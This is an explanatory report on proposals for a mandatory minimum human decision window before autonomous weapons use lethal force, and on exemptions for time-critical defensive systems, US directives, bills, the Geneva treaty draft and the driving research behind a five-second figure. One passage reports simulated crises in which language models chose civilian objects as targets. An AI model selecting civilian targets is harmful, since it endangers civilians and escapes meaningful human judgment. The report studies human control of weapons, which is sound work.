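# Mandatory human decision windows and exemptions for time-critical autonomous defensive systems

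## What is a mandatory human decision window?

A mandatory human decision window is a legal minimum time that must pass between a weapon system's recommendation to use lethal force and the use of that force. It gives a person time to judge the recommendation and stop a mistaken attack. The clearest proposal for such a rule comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, which asked Congress in April 2026 to set the minimum at five seconds, with exceptions. Military software can now propose targets faster than people can check them, and ARI worries that an operator who approves an attack under those conditions is not really making a decision.

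*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a later article from Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens with an imagined engagement (in military usage, the use of a weapon against a selected target). A naval intelligence officer is aboard a destroyer in the South China Sea. Targeting software picks out a vessel by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and records of normal traffic in the area. It reports 94 percent confidence that the vessel is a fast attack craft, ready to fire and closing on the carrier group, and recommends an engagement, which the officer can authorise immediately. She has time to read the confidence score but not to check whether the signal matched to the vessel really came from it, or whether the training data included that kind of hull seen from that angle. She approves, the system logs her approval, and the strike goes ahead.

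The decision window would open when the recommendation appears on her screen and close when the weapon fires. With a five-second minimum, the ship could not fire until five seconds after the recommendation appeared, even if she pressed the button sooner. The time the software spent combining its data would not count towards the five seconds, nor would the missile's flight time. Five seconds would hardly be enough for her to settle every doubt in the example, but she might notice that something looked wrong and refuse. ARI claims roughly that much benefit for the minimum.

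### In, on and out of the loop

The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the software is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile. A homing missile that guides itself after launch counts as semi-autonomous so long as a person chose its target.

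Public debate mostly uses different terms, which ARI takes from two American defence scholars, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it engages. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the system and correct it in time. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. But the Pentagon's autonomous category includes weapons both with and without a supervisor, so an "autonomous weapon" in an American document may have a person on the loop.

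The level of human involvement often depends more on how a military chooses to use a weapon than on the weapon's hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when the drone identifies a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. The same drone could operate with or without that decision, and switching between the two would mainly require a change of policy. A law that regulates how engagements are conducted can therefore cover uses that a law regulating types of weapon would miss.

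A compulsory delay also has a different effect at each level of human control. When a person is in the loop, the weapon already waits for approval, so the delay only prevents approvals made too quickly to mean much. When a person is on the loop, the delay makes the weapon hold its fire while the supervisor looks. When the human is out of the loop, a delay alone achieves nothing because nobody is there to use it.

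### Statutes, directives and orders

ARI wants its minimum in a statute. The Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) would have to obey that statute until Congress amended or repealed it, whereas the executive branch can rewrite the department's own directives without a vote in Congress. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the current Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, replacing a version from 2012. The directive may soon change again, because Just Security reports that a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

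Some internal guidance is even less binding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects. Officials on four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. The official who directed the review told KJZZ that those tenets came in a memo and were "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

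A commander's order binds the forces under that commander, who can tighten or loosen the order as the mission changes. Rules of engagement are orders from military authorities that say when, against whom and how forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for instance by forbidding fire near a hospital even where the law of war might permit it. But they cannot allow what the law forbids, so they could not set a window shorter than a statutory minimum. Under ARI's five-second minimum, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", commanders could still require longer windows where many civilians are present, the target is ambiguous or a mistake would be hard to reverse.

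The directive currently contains no such number. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. Horowitz (2025) adds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist in US policy. ARI's complaint is that an operator can satisfy the directive's standard by merely scanning a recommendation before authorising it. In ARI's reading, a system that acts on the recommendation without human approval can also satisfy it.

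### The proposal of April 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation describes itself as a nonprofit dedicated to policy advocacy (*Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Its president, Brad Carson, is a former general counsel to the US Army. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst there, wrote the proposal, *Hands on the Trigger*, and the later article that mentions the destroyer. The group had already taken a side in the wider dispute. In March 2026, Carson and a colleague joined other former officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its model in fully autonomous weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* argues for legislation, and its claims about human performance need checking against the research it cites.

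Viteznik's proposal centres on the "Human in the Loop Delay Minima", which sets aside at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. She draws the figure mainly from experiments on how quickly drivers regain awareness when an automated car hands back control, and from studies of how soldiers tell friend from foe. She presents five seconds as the lower end of the range in which judgment is possible, and does not claim it is the best length.

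The second part is a waiver, meaning a decision by a named authority that the minimum does not apply to a given operation, unit or period. Operational commanders could waive the five-second minimum when the mission made it necessary, and Congress would receive notice. Viteznik models these notices on the ones Congress already receives about nuclear posture, cyber operations and covert action. Lawmakers would learn how often commanders waive the minimum but would not approve each waiver.

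The third part is a set of categorical exclusions, which exempt certain systems from the minimum without requiring a waiver. These cover time-critical defensive systems, which are useful only if they act against an incoming attack within seconds or less. ARI gives two examples. Active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which armies mount on armoured vehicles, destroy incoming rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar weapons (C-RAM) shoot down shells and rockets within seconds of a radar detecting them. In both cases the target is a projectile already in flight, and physics determines the time available. The five-second default would cover lethal decisions about people or platforms such as ships and vehicles when the engagement is not time-critical.

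Viteznik's proposed five-second minimum is also meant to make human approval the legal baseline, with full autonomy as an exception that somebody has to justify. Today a programme office or a commander can move towards more autonomy in small steps, each reasonable on its own, without anyone having to defend the decision to remove the human. With a minimum in law, removing the human would require either a waiver signed by a commander or an exclusion written by Congress. This part of the argument does not depend much on whether the right minimum is four seconds or eight.

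Viteznik also distinguishes newer systems from the automatic weapons that militaries have used for decades. The Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why an input led to an output. Newer systems instead learn their decision rules from examples, and they can fail without warning on anything unlike those examples. She cites Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images, which developers first trained on pictures from the Middle East, mostly Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and analysts tried to use Maven to track refugees there, it was of little use until developers trained it on new satellite images. Such an error may look just like a correct answer on the operator's screen, and time pressure strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking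 it enough.

She calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition". Operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. She therefore also calls for AI systems to pass a certification before the department awards a contract, with a document for each system listing its known failures and the uses for which it is unfit. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made a similar point about approval in general. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that a person supervising several systems at once could spot a wrong recommendation in time.

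ARI concedes that American forces that must wait five seconds will be at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. It replies that slow data links and limited computing power near the front already delay US systems. That is true, but a mandatory window would add to those delays.

The mandatory human decision window is still a proposal, not law. In June, Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, asked the Armed Services committees to use the annual defence bill to keep humans in control of lethal decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that in July three members of the House introduced H.R. 9729, a bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. That wording allows any of these kinds of involvement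 and sets no minimum time for the decision.

### What the proposal leaves open

A statute based on the paper would first have to define when the decision window starts and what it covers. ARI starts it at the machine's recommendation, but an operator may be busy with another screen at that moment or may face six recommendations at once. A single recommendation might also cover a whole formation of tanks, since the Pentagon lets an operator select a group, and the statute would have to say whether the group gets one window or each tank gets its own. It would also have to specify what happens when the window ends. Viteznik writes that the minimum "constrains fully autonomous functions to semi-autonomous functions", but a delay alone cannot do that. A weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects is still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. To make approval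 the default, the statute would have to require the operator's explicit approval before the weapon fires.

The waiver is equally vague. "Operational commander" could mean a four-star officer in charge of a region or the captain of one ship, and the paper sets no limit on how long a waiver may last and no deadline for telling Congress. Jamming makes it harder to decide on a waiver. Viteznik accepts that the military case for autonomy is strongest when an enemy jams the link between a weapon and its operator, because a drone that must wait for approval is then useless. She also holds that mistakes are most dangerous then, because nobody can call the weapon back. A commander who expects jamming would have to ask for the waiver before the mission, when they know least about what the weapon will encounter.

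Trophy and C-RAM clearly fit the exclusion for inbound munitions because they fire at projectiles. Patriot and Aegis are harder to classify because they can engage both missiles and aircraft with people aboard. By ARI's own account, these systems leave a supervisor a window in the low single digits of seconds, which may be shorter than the proposed minimum. A missile would fall under the exclusion and an aircraft under the five-second default, so the crew must use part of that window to tell which one they are facing.

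## What do existing rules, pending bills and treaty drafts require?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a House bill from July 2026 and the draft treaty text from Geneva all require some form of human judgment or oversight, but none sets a minimum time for a person to exercise it. The directive and the treaty draft mention time mainly to limit how long a weapon may operate by itself. The three also treat defence against incoming missiles and shells quite differently, which matters when drafting an exclusion from ARI's five-second minimum.

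### What the Pentagon's directive requires

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" a design standard for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon and attaches several duties to it. Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The display must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed services must certify operators' training.

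The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. For example, if a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for enemy radars for half an hour, the drone must stop or get further input when the time is up. Until then, it may attack a radar one second after finding it. ARI's minimum would delay each attack but not change the length of the search.

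Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when forces receive them for operational use. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they want test results, a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring changes that could make the weapon fail. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. Retraining a weapon's software for a new theatre, as developers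 had to do with Maven for Ukraine, might well count as a substantial change.

These officials could reject a weapon that leaves its operator too little time to intervene. But they review its design and planned use, often years before anyone fires it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One is the semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode, an exemption that covers much of what worries ARI. If software recommends a vessel and an officer approves the strike, a person has selected the target, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous however quickly the officer decided. Targeting software that is separate from any weapon may not be covered by the directive at all, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. The senior review therefore applies mainly to weapons that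 select targets themselves, and leaves out most hurried human approvals.

Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming, are exempt too, as are certain defensive weapons that select and engage targets by themselves under an operator's supervision. All of these exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard and undergo testing and a legal review. The directive also calls for programme staff to document why a weapon is exempt, and senior commanders in the field may not use it outside the exempt uses without specific approval. By contrast, a weapon covered by ARI's exclusion would have no minimum decision window.

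### How the defensive exemption widened

The Department of Defense wrote the first defensive exemption in November 2012 and broadened it in January 2023. Both versions refer to "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than defenders can deal with one by one.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A person supervises the weapon | An operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage |
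| Targets | Any target except humans | Materiel targets |
| Defence of bases with people present | Local defence of the base | Local defence, including by networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Defence of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Weapons on board | Weapons on board, networked weapons, or both |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt when the vehicle or vessel is on operations |
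| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation attacks | The same for bases and crewed platforms; no such condition for uncrewed ones |

The 2012 exemption suited a deck gun that shoots at missiles approaching its own ship. Under the 2023 wording, a launcher on a second ship could defend the first using data from a shared network. The supervisor may then be far from both the weapon and the people it protects.

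Adding uncrewed vehicles is a bigger change. A delay in defending a crewed ship against a missile may kill the crew, whereas a delay in defending a drone boat may lose only the boat. Yet the 2023 directive is looser about the drone boat, since it does not require the attack to be time-critical and omits the words "local defense". Read literally, the exemption could cover a supervised weapon that fires on a small craft slowly approaching an uncrewed vessel, even when a person would have plenty of time to check the target first.

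The Pentagon's 2012 directive ruled out "selecting humans as targets" under the exemption, and the 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning objects. Neither version specifies whether the exemption applies when the object is a boat or aircraft with people aboard. A statute that copied the Pentagon's wording would leave the same uncertainty about Patriot and Aegis.

The 2012 directive also expressly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be designed so that, if it lost its communications link, it would not start choosing targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence, but it has much the same effect because it denies the semi-autonomous exemption to any weapon with an autonomous mode. A drone that selects its own targets when jammed would therefore normally need senior approval.

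### The White House order to revise the directive

This text may soon change. By June 2026, President Trump had directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The memorandum was already out when Just Security published its article on 24 July, so if the 90 days ran from the memorandum's date, they had ended by late October. The department does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the one to work from. Officials may have finished a review and decided to change nothing, or they may have missed the deadline.

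Other orders have pushed for faster purchases of autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance on counter-drone weapons in the autumn and a corrected copy in November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it aims to reform the department's long approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. Supervised guns that defend staffed bases against drones are already exempt from the senior review, so faster purchasing could put many more of them into service without any change to the directive.

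Offensive weapons are on a similar schedule. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September in which Hegseth ordered work towards a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The next day, the Army issued guidance on fielding autonomous combat vehicles, artillery, rockets and missiles by fiscal year 2028. Any of these weapons that chose their own ground targets would not fit the defensive exemptions. Senior officials would have to review them under the present directive, and a less demanding new version would affect these weapons most.

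### The House bill

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), which Representative Don Beyer of Virginia introduced in the U.S. House with Representatives Barrett and Jacobs, would write a human role into law. The bill covers any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". It would therefore cover recommendation software like that in ARI's destroyer example, which the Pentagon's senior review does not cover.

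The bill makes every such use of force subject to "human command responsibility", a term it does not define. The Secretary of Defense would have to set up procedures that identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use. The bill's wording on human involvement in intentionally lethal uses is loose enough that a supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it would seem to satisfy the requirement.

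A stricter requirement would apply for five years after enactment. A commander or operator would have to verify any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The officer on the destroyer could not rely on the confidence score alone. She might look at a camera feed, call another ship or ask an analyst whether the intercepted signal came from that vessel. Any of these would probably take longer than five seconds but, unlike a five-second wait alone, would give her more evidence for her decision.

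The clause does not say when the check must take place, so a commander might argue that checking a list of targets before the mission was enough. It is also unclear whether a second AI system could serve as the "secondary source", because the words about artificial intelligence may apply only to "data". The clause would most restrict weapons that find their own targets after launch. If an operator has to verify each target, a drone cut off by jamming could not lawfully attack anything that nobody had checked beforehand. On that reading, the House bill would restrict autonomous weapons more tightly than ARI's five seconds.

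The bill's exclusion for defensive weapons is also wide. The requirements would not apply to any "United States missile defense system" or to other defence systems designed to intercept missiles, munitions "or other weapons" used against the United States or its armed forces. The exclusion would apply even if the attack is not time-critical and no one supervises the weapon. If Patriot counts as a missile defence system, its crew would be outside the bill's requirements even when firing at an aircraft, a case that ARI's default would normally cover.

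The exclusion might not cover a US gun protecting an ally's city from rockets, because the rockets are not aimed at the United States or its forces. US forces often defend other countries' territory, so an American statute with a decision window would need to settle whether the exclusion applies in such cases.

Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation" would still apply alongside the bill, so an excluded weapon would have to meet the Pentagon's own standards. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary would have to tell the Armed Services committees how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. Congress would then have some evidence of the military drawbacks of human checks, which both ARI and its critics now have to estimate.

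### The Senate bills and the defence authorisation

The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The committee finished the draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the language on autonomous weapons comes from a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. Because the Republican majority accepted it into the draft, this language has a better chance of becoming law than it would as a separate bill.

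The committee's text would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly explain the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise systems, stop them and take manual control through a fail-safe. Systems would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The requirements that the Arms Control Association lists include no minimum time for human decisions, so a weapon could meet all of them and still give its supervisor only half a second to stop it.

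The text would also write the 2023 directive's senior review into law, so the executive branch could no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive. If the final wording copied the directive's exemptions unchanged, the broad exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would also become law.

A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could eventually show whether operators catch wrong recommendations and how long they take, if the systems log when each recommendation appeared and when the operator responded. The committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work under realistic conditions. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which makes the promise of rigorous testing harder to believe.

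The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, and Section 917 of its draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The draft's only categorical ban on autonomy would bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, introduced on 2 June, would go further on that subject and ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left her ban out. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each made their own proposals. Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed a bill together, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. The association's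 account of these bills deals more with nuclear weapons and surveillance than with the moments before an engagement, so they offer little help in choosing a decision window.

The authorisation bill was still unfinished in October 2026, when the National Law Review noted that Section 917 was only in the Senate version and might not be in the final act. The rules on human judgment were also still a committee's proposal. Both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign it, and lawmakers often drop or rewrite provisions while agreeing on that text.

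### The treaty draft in Geneva

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its member states decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a result. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by a Dutch ambassador drafted elements that a future agreement could contain.

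The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an expert draft dated 18 December 2025, defines lethal autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons. It would ban their use where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (the law of war) requires. For the weapons that remain lawful, it would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

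The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) says states "should" ensure human control by limiting the types of target, the area and duration of the operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. States should also ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy or disable itself. A person should assess the legal obligations, particularly as they bear on what the weapon identifies, selects and engages. The group also asks states to reduce automation bias as far as possible.

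A limit on how long a weapon may operate restricts how much can change between a person's last judgment and the weapon's last shot. A drone that may search for only ten minutes is less likely to encounter an unexpected school bus than one that may search all day. But the limit does not make the drone wait before it fires. The requirement for "timely" deactivation comes closer to a decision window because a supervisor needs time to deactivate anything. However, the draft does not specify how much time, and a self-destruct mechanism may be enough to satisfy the requirement.

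The draft also leaves open when the human judgment has to take place. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye holds that the experts' final report creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government that shares this view could argue that its commander exercised judgment while planning the mission and need not review the target again. ARI's proposal rules out that argument, because its five-second window begins only when the machine makes a recommendation.

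The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules that go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes the elements in the experts' draft report as capturing much of what states had come to agree on. The ICRC asks states to keep all of these elements, including any limits on duration and requirements for timely deactivation. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. Houses and bridges are not military by nature, and become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them or where they stand.

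The Red Cross proposal's ban on targeting people resembles the condition in the Pentagon's 2012 exemption, but nobody could approve an exception to the ban. Under the Pentagon's policy, a weapon that selected humans lost the exemption, but senior officials could still approve it.

The December draft does not exempt defence against munitions. Its definition covers a C-RAM gun that fires by itself, because the experts specify that a weapon used only to destroy objects can still count as a lethal autonomous weapon. They allow for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later but name none. The chair had put forward a revised version of this part of the text in September 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

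Such an exclusion may matter less here than in ARI's plan. A gun that guards one base and shoots only at incoming shells can easily meet limits on area, duration and type of target. A shell in flight is also military by nature, so the Red Cross restrictions would hardly affect the gun. But a five-second delay could make it useless, so a rule that delays every shot needs an exclusion for defensive systems from the start.

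The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed it. The final wording may differ from the December draft.

It then went to the convention's review conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners wanted the conference to order treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline, as set out in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In the early hours of 21 November, states instead agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*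 (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations a month earlier in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main obstacles to consensus, chiefly because they opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The new mandate runs until late 2028, and even then the three governments could refuse to make the result binding. Before that date, an enforceable minimum for American forces would have to come from the US government.

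## How long does a person need to check a machine's recommendation?

The time needed depends on what the person has to check. People can react to an alert within a second or two. In the driving experiment behind much of ARI's case, people needed roughly 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were, and after 20 seconds they were still getting better at telling which cars were faster than their own. Finding an error that the display doesn't show can take far longer. Five seconds may be enough to catch an obvious mistake, but ARI's sources do not show that it is enough to judge a recommendation properly.

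### Where the five seconds come from

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) bases its five-second figure on two thresholds. In its April paper, ARI claims that people cannot build even minimally effective situation awareness, meaning a working grasp of what is around them and what is about to happen, in less than about three seconds. It also claims that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less and less. The April paper places five seconds at the lower bound of the range in which judgment is possible, while a later ARI article places it in the middle. Five is halfway between three and seven, but neither document offers evidence about five seconds itself.

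The later article adds an upper limit on the wait. It argues that delays of about ten seconds did real harm in research on how soldiers tell friend from foe, so a five-second wait leaves some margin. ARI calls driving a close civilian analogue and acknowledges that research on its own question is limited.

ARI claims in the April paper that judgment becomes possible at around five seconds, but also writes that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in time. Read literally, the second statement would rule out five seconds as well. The two periods are not quite the same, because the ten seconds ran from detection to impact and ARI's five would run from recommendation to firing, but the statements are still hard to reconcile.

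The idea of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, who divides it into three levels. These are perception (noticing what is there), comprehension (working out what those things mean together) and projection (anticipating what will happen next). On the destroyer in ARI's example, the officer would first have to find the vessel on her screen and see what else is nearby, then work out whether it is an attack craft or one of several fishing boats, and then judge whether it will come close enough to threaten the carrier. Each level depends on the one before, so if finding the vessel takes the whole window, she has no time left to assess it.

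### What the driving study measured

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted one, three, seven, nine, 12 or 20 seconds. Four or six other cars drove nearby at constant speeds and never changed lane. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead map, with no time limit, and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. The researchers then measured how far each reconstruction was from the scene in the clip.

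| What participants had to judge | Clip length after which more time made no clear difference |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds |
| The overall layout of the cars | 7 seconds |
| The positions of the cars | 12 seconds |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | None: people were still improving at 20 seconds |

ARI's seven-second figure matches the results for the number of cars and their layout, but it is too low for their positions and much too low for relative speed. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before watching how they move. Participants' eye movements fit that explanation. From about two to four seconds, they looked about equally at the road and the mirrors, and later they looked more at the road and switched less often.

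Relative speed matters in the destroyer example because the officer has to know whether the vessel is closing on the carrier group. A ship's console would normally show the vessel's speed and heading, so she would not have to estimate them by eye as the drivers did. But those figures come from the same sensors and software that produced the recommendation she is supposed to check.

Less evidence supports the three-second threshold. In a pilot study, seven people watched traffic clips and pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over the car. The shortest time was three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. In the main experiment, people did better after three seconds than after one on most measures. Neither result establishes a point below which awareness is useless.

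A bigger problem for ARI is that going from three seconds to seven made little difference on most measures. The study reports each improvement as an effect size, the average change divided by how much that change varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The extra four seconds produced an effect of 0.11 for the number of cars, 0.16 for their positions and 0.26 for relative speed. Only the overall layout improved noticeably, at 0.56. Going from three seconds to 20 produced an effect of 1.69 for relative speed. With so few participants, the smaller figures could easily be off in either direction, but they give little reason to prefer five seconds to three.

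Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general warning time because the time people need depends heavily on the traffic. Distant cars and busier roads made the task harder. The researchers also suspect that their figures are too low. Their participants came from an engineering university and probably had better spatial skills than most people. The participants were also alert, knew what they would be asked and had nothing else to do. An operator who is busy with another screen when a recommendation appears would probably need longer.

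Unlike the participants, some operators would already know the situation when a recommendation arrives. An officer who has watched a vessel for ten minutes knows roughly where it is and how it has behaved, so she may need only a moment to compare the recommendation with what she has seen. Five seconds could be plenty for her but far too little for a colleague who has just sat down. The military also could not rely only on asking crews whether they had enough time, because people in the driving study who felt short of time did not necessarily do worse than the others.

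### Reacting, understanding and finding an error

Earlier experiments on drivers taking back control of an automated car, summarised by Lu and colleagues, show how different these tasks are. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up from what they were doing after about half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about three. These are reaction times, and a driver can make all these movements without understanding the situation.

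In another simulator study, Mok and colleagues found in 2015 that only a few drivers got through a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. This is probably the most favourable result for ARI's five-second minimum among those that Lu and colleagues describe, though ARI does not mention it. However, the drivers knew that they had to act and needed to steer safely, whereas a weapon operator has to decide whether the machine is right.

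Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate in *Take over!* that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. ARI treats seven seconds as the point where further waiting brings diminishing returns, but a distracted operator may only be able to begin making an informed judgment around then.

Hidden dangers take even longer to detect. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Lu and colleagues compared drivers who took over the car four, six, eight or 12 seconds before a hazard they had to anticipate with drivers who had driven the whole way. They report that drivers who took over needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the others. This is the closest driving equivalent to a wrong recommendation, because the driver has to look for the danger without any warning.

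Expertise helps mostly with obvious signs. Lu and colleagues also cite a 1988 study in which radiologists saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 percent and 74 percent. A trained person can therefore detect a good deal at a glance, but even with unlimited time the radiologists missed about a quarter of the subtle cancers.

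Some errors in a targeting recommendation are not visible on the screen, such as a signal matched to the wrong vessel or a hull type missing from the training data. Looking at the confidence score for longer would not reveal either one.

Other recommendations may identify the target correctly and still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with three general-purpose language models. All three chose civilian objects as targets in some runs, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. The models were off the shelf and released in 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about military systems today. But a person who received such a recommendation would need to find out what a building is used for and who is inside, which could easily take minutes or hours.

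### Old data and a delay before firing

The study behind ARI's ten-second upper limit tested aids that help infantry avoid shooting their own side, not how long a person needs to check a machine's recommendation. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), students and staff of a Canadian defence research agency volunteered to play a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked past one at a time, and the player had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Players could tell them apart by their weapons, uniforms and way of walking, and by whether they were aiming a rifle.

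In the first experiment, 24 people played without help, with a rifle light that turned blue when they aimed at a friend, and with a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Both aids helped players hit more enemies and fewer friends. Another 24 people took part in the second experiment, although the researchers discarded one person's data. These players always had the map, but in two of the four rounds it showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier.

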